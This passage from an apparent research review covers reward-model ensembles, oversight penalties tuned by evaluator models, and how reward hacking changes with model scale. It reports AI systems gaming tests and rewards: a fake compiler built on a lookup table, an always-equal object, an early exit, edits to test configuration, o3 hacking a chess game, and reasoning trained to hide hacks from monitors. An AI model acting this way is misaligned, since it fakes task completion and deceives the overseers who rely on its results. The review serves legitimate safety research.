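The misalignment term grows as the agents' preferences move away from their principals'. The number r converts the agents' units of welfare into the principals'. Miscalibration arises when the agents, as a group, give some principals more weight than the measure of the principals' welfare does. Even perfectly aligned, capable and cooperative agents might then choose an outcome that greatly favours one person.

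Each measure guarantees very little without the others. Sourbut and colleagues prove that two perfectly aligned and capable agents can have a single equilibrium that loses almost all the welfare at stake. This can happen even when collective alignment is close to 1. Small errors can also compound. For any error rate above zero, there is a game where flawless play gives everyone their best outcome, but play with errors of that size can bring welfare close to its minimum.

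A penalty on one agent's behaviour can bring its preferences closer to its principal's, but it doesn't make a group cooperate. Better cooperation can also be unsafe, since agents that coordinate well could divide a harmful job so that each stays below its own threshold. If the agents' preferences oppose their principals', greater capability makes things worse for the principals. The theorem doesn't show this effect because its misalignment term already allows for the worst such agents could do.

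Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes, holding three of the measures at 0.9 and varying the fourth. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. Sourbut and colleagues conclude that alignment mattered more than capability in these games because coordination is easy in small games. The limits became looser in larger games. Alignment was much easier than capability to estimate from observed play, since an observer may never see the better outcomes that the agents missed.

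### Adding evaluators

When several evaluators judge one agent, the designer has to choose how to combine their scores. Suppose two reward models score an answer 5 and 7, and two other checks give it penalties of 1 and 2. The table shows the effect of adding a lenient evaluator (a reward of 9, or no penalty) or a strict one (a reward of 2, or a penalty of 4).

| Rule | Before | With a lenient one | With a strict one |
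|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Average reward | 6 | 7 | 4.7 |
| Sum of penalties | 3 | 3 | 7 |

If evaluators are combined by taking the lowest score, or by summing penalties that are each zero or more, adding an evaluator can't make the judgement of any option more lenient. A new score can't raise the lowest one, and a new penalty can't reduce the sum. If doing nothing keeps a fixed score, the set of options that beat it therefore can't grow as evaluators are added. Averaging doesn't guarantee this, because a new evaluator can move the average up or down.

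Stricter scores don't always lead to better choices, though. Suppose two evaluators both give a good answer 5 and a bad one 4, while a third gives the good answer 1 and the bad one 4. Taking each answer's lowest score favours the bad answer, 4 to 1.

Taking the lowest score protects against overrating as long as at least one evaluator rates the answer correctly. If each of five evaluators independently overrates a bad answer one time in five, all five do so about once in 3,100. A program that searches through 10,000 bad answers would still find about three that all five overrate. If the evaluators share their errors completely, it would find about 2,000, the same as with one evaluator. The rule also makes the system less useful because it penalizes more good answers. If each evaluator independently marks down a good answer one time in ten, at least one of five does so 41% of the time.

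### Reward-model ensembles

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained for the same purpose. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds. They tested three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human judgement, and in some experiments they flipped a quarter of its preference labels to imitate human disagreement.

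In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, true reward never fell when answers were chosen by the lowest-score or variance rule, but it eventually fell under the average rule when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the two cautious rules reduced the decline in true reward but didn't eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the trained model considerably worse. Four or five reward models worked about equally well, and both worked better than three. Coste and colleagues warn that taking the lowest score can hurt performance because it is so cautious, but in their experiments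 it always did at least as well as a single model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each, giving 25 for each task and model size. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But after a policy had trained against one of them, their scores for its answers differed much more, especially between reward models from different pretraining runs.

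The source of the variety therefore mattered. On a summarization task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the starting model 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Using five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and using five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. Taking the lowest score generally worked less well than the other rules for combining scores, although it did slightly better than averaging with small models on this task.

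Even the most varied ensembles of reward models shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can push a model's answers so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

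### What later theory adds

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging reward models removes their independent errors but not their shared ones, which carry over to the policy. As the number of reward models n grows, the true reward of the best KL-penalized policy approaches what it would be with the average of infinitely many such models, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

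Suppose every reward model overrates a certain answer by 1 point and also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging four models cuts the standard deviation of the independent error to 1, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 0.2, but adding models never reduces the shared 1-point error. The proof assumes bounded rewards, and the paper's experiments don't test ensembles.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the average and the lowest score are two ends of a single rule:

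combined reward = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

where r is each model's score. A large β gives almost the average, and a β near zero gives almost the lowest score. For moderate disagreement, the rule is close to the average minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The table shows both for ten models, eight of which score an answer 5 and two of which score it 1. The average is 4.2 and the variance is 2.56.

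| β | Combined reward | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.06 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 2.54 | 2.92 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | −8.6 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a score far below any individual model's score in the ensemble. Adding a model that rates an answer highly can also lower the combined score. If two models score an answer 5, the combined score is 5. If a third scores it 11, the average rises to 7 but the variance rises to 8, so with λ = 0.5 the combined score falls to 3.

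Hahami and colleagues recommend taking the lowest score only where a reward model might be wrong by any amount, because this rule ignores all the other models' scores. They also note that five models give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty with prompted language models as well as ensembles. All these rules depend on the evaluators' possible errors showing up in the uncertainty estimates, whereas the chi-squared penalty limits the use of rare answers even when every evaluator rates them highly.

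### Adjusting the weight after each loss

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by Overman and Bayati, adds up penalties from several evaluators and changes λ while the agent is working. At each step, the agent has a list of possible actions, including a cautious baseline action. Each evaluator i gives every action a a score qᵢ(a). The penalty is

D(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(baseline)|

and the agent takes the action with the highest U(a) − λD(a), where U is its own score for the action. The evaluators don't have to agree on what is good. But because the penalty is symmetric, an action that every evaluator considers much better than the baseline has a high penalty too.

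After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight with the same kind of rule that developers use to enforce a limit during training:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005. One such loss therefore offsets 19 harmless steps, so λ stays level overall when one step in 20 causes a loss, which is the 5% target.

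The guarantee requires that a high enough λ eliminates losses. This holds if there are finitely many states and actions, the baseline action never causes a loss, and at least one evaluator scores each other action differently from the baseline. Some weight L is then high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. If λ reaches L, the next loss is zero and λ falls, so a λ that starts low never rises above L + η. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

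total loss = αT + (final λ − starting λ)/η

Since the final λ is at most L + η, the total loss is at most αT + (L − starting λ)/η + 1. This bound holds whatever situations the agent meets, even if an adversary chooses them.

Suppose L is 2, the starting λ is 0 and η is 0.1. The agent can then incur up to 21 units of loss beyond its target, which allows an average loss of 26% over 100 steps but only 5.2% over 10,000. A more capable agent may find actions with greater advantages over the baseline. An action that scores 40 more than the baseline and has a penalty of 4 would raise L to 10 and the allowance to 101. The limit on the long-run average still holds, but the agent can do more harm before λ is high enough to deter it. If every evaluator gives a harmful action the same score as the baseline, the action's penalty is zero and no λ can deter the agent from taking it.

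As written, the update also lets λ fall below zero after a run of harmless steps. The agent would then gain from departing from the baseline. Setting a lower limit of zero on λ prevents this and leaves the guarantee intact.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, played the games. At each step, it rated about five options on a scale from 0 to 10. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as evaluators, each covering one ethical concern, such as honesty or fairness. The baseline was the option with the fewest violations, and the loss counted violations beyond that minimum. The table gives averages for one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, over ten runs of 100 steps.

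| Setting | Violations | Highest λ | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets, although the guarantee alone is weak over 100 steps. At the 15% target, the penalty cut violations by about two fifths without lowering the reward. At the 5% target, the reward was about a quarter lower than without a penalty.

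The small models restrained the larger one with help from separate calls to Sonnet 4.5, which detected the violations. The system used these violations to choose the baseline and update λ. Outside a game, reliable reports of harm may arrive late or not at all. Overman and Bayati show that a bounded delay only adds to the temporary excess, and that random errors average out over time. They also caution that the method suits frequent, tolerable losses better than extremely rare catastrophes, because it raises λ only after a loss has occurred.

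## Reward hacking measured in weaker and stronger models

Stronger models exploit flawed objectives more than weaker ones in some experiments and less in others. They tend to do so more when an exploit scores higher than honest work, and less when they can get a full score honestly. Most of these experiments change the model or the reward, but few change the shape of a penalty.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) state the common expectation that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. They argue that a single score can't represent everything people want, so some bad answers score as well as good ones, and stronger optimization finds more of them.

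### Sudden drops in simulated worlds

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* was an early systematic test of this expectation. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments and scored them on the true reward. They enlarged the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
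|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes, abruptly |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
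| Atari game | Penalty on shooting added | No |
| Glucose | Cost of treatment left out | Yes, gradually |

Four of these proxies have the right terms but the wrong weights, like a penalty with a badly chosen λ. True reward fell in only one of those four cases, compared with four of the five where the proxy measured the wrong thing or only part of the right one. Nine proxies are too few to establish a rule, and a wrong weight can also do harm in other ways. In a test on the Atari game, the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, and true reward first rose and then fell with longer training.

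The abrupt drops in true reward came with a change in strategy. In the traffic task, where the proxy reward was average speed, agents with small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with large networks blocked the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the last car merges, all 21 might travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 20 might travel at 22, which raises the average speed to 20.95, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrive. There is no intermediate option between merging and stopping, so the true reward drops suddenly once an agent is capable enough to find the plan of blocking the ramp.

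In the pandemic simulation, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many signs of infection were visible. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the proxy did not measure how unpopular such early restrictions might be.

Greater capability raised both the agent's reward and the true reward, the game score, in a version of the Atari game that rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. However, some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level.

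Pan and colleagues also varied capability without changing the size of the network. When they let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. Giving the pandemic agent better information about infections had a similar but smaller effect. A designer who watched only the proxy would have missed both declines, so Pan and colleagues suggest comparing new policies with a trusted one to detect unusual behaviour, instead of relying on trends in reward.

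### Coding agents and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents for reward hacking and found that stronger language models did better. The 30 tasks ranged from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Held-out tests checked whether the features worked together. For a database, for example, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test used both in one query. The held-out tests added nothing to the written requirements, so a correct program would pass both sets. The paper measured reward hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests.

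All the models scored close to full marks on the visible tests. The gap was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores, but even the strongest model had one. Longer tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

This measure counts some incompetence as reward hacking. In most failures, the agent had written parts that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from another table. Deliberate exploits were rare. A weak model can therefore have a large gap between its visible and held-out scores without trying to fool the tests, and some of the improvement in stronger models is better programming.

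More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out test scores, and the worst cases often got worse. In one run, an agent first wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It also wrote a fake compiler that looked up the right output for each visible test in a 2,900-line table, and this passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones. The search program kept the fake because it chose candidates by their visible scores.

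Zhao and colleagues also showed the agents tests that combined features. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points. More thorough tests seem to help when an agent can do the work but has had no reason to, and may not help when the work is too hard for it.

### Refusals in models that read images

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the reward and the size of the model together. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their poorest reward depended mainly on whether the model refused:

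| Question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | 1.5 |

If the model assigns probability p to a question being risky, refusing has the higher expected reward when p is above one third, since 6p is then greater than 3(1 − p). The reward therefore favors refusing many questions that are probably harmless. A better reward gave less weight to refusals and added up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. Refusing a harmless question earns few of these points.

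A much larger model then judged the results. It counted an answer as hacking if, for example, the answer refused a harmless question or was generic and ignored the image.

| Parameters | Hacking, poor reward | Hacking, better reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

The largest model hacked 57% less than the smallest under the poor reward, and the better reward cut hacking by 40% in the smallest model. If these two effects were independent, together they would give a hacking rate of 11.0%, close to the 11.9% in the table.

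Size may have this effect because larger models are surer which questions are risky. When p is close to 0 or 1, a threshold of one third leads to nearly the same decisions as a threshold of one half. Yao and colleagues also found a result that fits this explanation. When they added questions on the border between harmless and risky, hacking under the better reward rose at every model size, including from 25.5% to 30.6% in the smallest model.

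The poor reward still made many of the largest model's answers worse. The judge scored 54.9% of the model's answers below those from before reinforcement learning, though it classed only 18.3% as hacking. Under the better reward, 26.4% of answers got worse.

A third reward added a bonus for mentioning things in the image and a penalty for unsupported words, both based on keyword matching. This increased hacking by 2 to 3 points at every model size compared with the better reward. The bonus grew with the square root of the share of listed items that the model mentioned, so naming one item from a list of 19, about the average length, earned 23% of the maximum. On questions about charts, where another model checked whether the answer matched the image, adding evidence to the reward lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. The two tests differed in task as well as checker, so the checker may not explain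 the whole difference in results.

Larger models didn't always hack less. One stress test gave a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for most other answers. Between 2 and 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% with the training method GRPO and between 67% and 68% with RLOO. It fell only with a third method, DAPO, from 67.2% to 45.5%.

### Learning what the tests miss

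In contrast, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found much more hacking in larger models. They trained models on programming problems with incomplete tests, which a model could fool by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the program early, or changing the file that configures the tests. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on a complete set.

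They also measured whether each model understood such exploits. They showed it solutions that fooled the tests and asked whether each one was correct, whether limited tests would accept it, and why. The understanding score is the share of these solutions for which the model answered all three questions well.

| Parameters | Hacking after training | Understanding score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% | 0.10 |
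| 7 billion | 48% | 0.62 |
| 14 billion | 65% | 0.78 |

Beigi and colleagues call this pattern threshold-like. With only three model sizes, a threshold between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is hard to distinguish from a steep but gradual rise, and the smallest model still hacked occasionally. A likely reason for the difference between sizes is that training can't reinforce an exploit the model never tries.

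The 14-billion-parameter model's performance on the real task, measured by the complete tests, peaked at 49% after about 100 training steps, then fell to 12% as hacking became dominant. In its reasoning at step 40, the model treated a hack as a correct solution in 82% of cases. By step 200, this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model acknowledged that the output was wrong. The understanding score passed 0.35 at about step 124, some 40 steps before hacking became frequent, so it could serve as an early warning.

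They then copied this model at a point where 40% of its solutions were hacks, and continued training the copies with different rewards. When they blocked two of the three exploits, the model switched to the remaining one and used it in 49% to 61% of solutions, depending on which exploit was left. A penalty on a list of known exploits would probably have the same weakness. Using the complete tests as the reward stopped most of the hacking but did not remove what the model had learned about the exploits. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the understanding score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

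### Why the results point both ways

More capable models are better at both honest work and finding exploits. Suppose a model can do a task honestly with probability h and, independently, can find an exploit with probability e. The table compares a weaker model, with h = 0.2 and e = 0.3, and a stronger one, with h = 0.8 and e = 0.9. In the second row, h is zero for both.

| Situation | Hacking rate | Weaker | Stronger |
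|---|---|---|---|
| Model hacks only when it can't do the task honestly | (1 − h) × e | 24% | 18% |
| Nobody can do the task honestly | e | 30% | 90% |
| The exploit earns more than honest work | e | 30% | 90% |

The coding tasks in *SpecBench* are closest to the first row, because a correct program would pass every visible test. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a case like the second row, in which researchers at Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly, while the earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36%. The traffic simulation belongs in the third row, because blocking the ramp gives a higher average speed than merging.

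The programming problems used by Beigi and colleagues fall between the first and third rows. An honest solution could earn full marks, but the 14-billion-parameter model's best score on the complete tests was only about 49%, so exploits earned more on average. A model that could solve nearly all the problems honestly would have less to gain from cheating. Hacking might therefore fall again in models larger than those in the comparison, but these results can't show whether it would.

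The experiments also measure different things. A 30-point gap between scores on visible and held-out tests could mean that 30% of the programs are complete fakes, or that every program is an honest attempt that fails 30% of the held-out tests. The hacking rate would be 30% in the first case and zero in the second.

The experiments also differ in whether the model was trained on the flawed objective. The coding agents in *SpecBench* and the chess players had finished training, so their behaviour reflected existing habits. In the other experiments, training rewarded the exploits directly, which gives a model that is good at finding them more chances to learn them. Such habits can also spread to other tasks. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on hacks that did little harm raised successful hacking on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%. The effect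 was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, although the tasks were artificial and similar in structure.

Results from a single reward may not apply to others. If Pan and colleagues had tested network size only on the Atari game, they would have found no fall in true reward. Beigi and colleagues compared model sizes under only one flawed reward, so the rise in hacking they found may depend on how easy that reward's three exploits were to find.

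Comparisons between commercial models are harder to interpret because companies change how they train their models between releases. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, but this doesn't show that greater capability caused the drop.

### Which experiments vary the penalty

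None of the four main experiments changes the shape of a penalty while keeping the rest of the objective fixed.

| Experiment | Changes in capability | Changes in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* | Network size, training time, precision of actions, quality of observations | Nine proxies, four of them with wrong weights |
| Zhao and colleagues | Model and amount of search | Which tests the agent can see |
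| Yao and colleagues | Model size | Several rewards, with the KL weight fixed at 0.04 |
| Beigi and colleagues | Model size | One reward across sizes, several at 14 billion parameters |

The first and third experiments vary both capability and the objective. But the proxies with wrong weights change the size of a penalty, not its shape, and the rewards for image questions differ in several ways at once.

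The best-of-N sampling experiments in earlier sections come closest to a direct test, because they vary the amount of search both with and without a chi-squared penalty. The bounded-reward experiments compare shapes on models of several sizes, but the training method also changes from model to model. OpenAI's overoptimization curves cover two sizes of policy but don't compare penalty shapes on them. A more direct test would train models of several sizes on the same flawed reward, once with each penalty shape, and measure the harm separately.

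Measuring harm separately matters because training can change a measured signal without improving the behaviour behind it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. In the passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.
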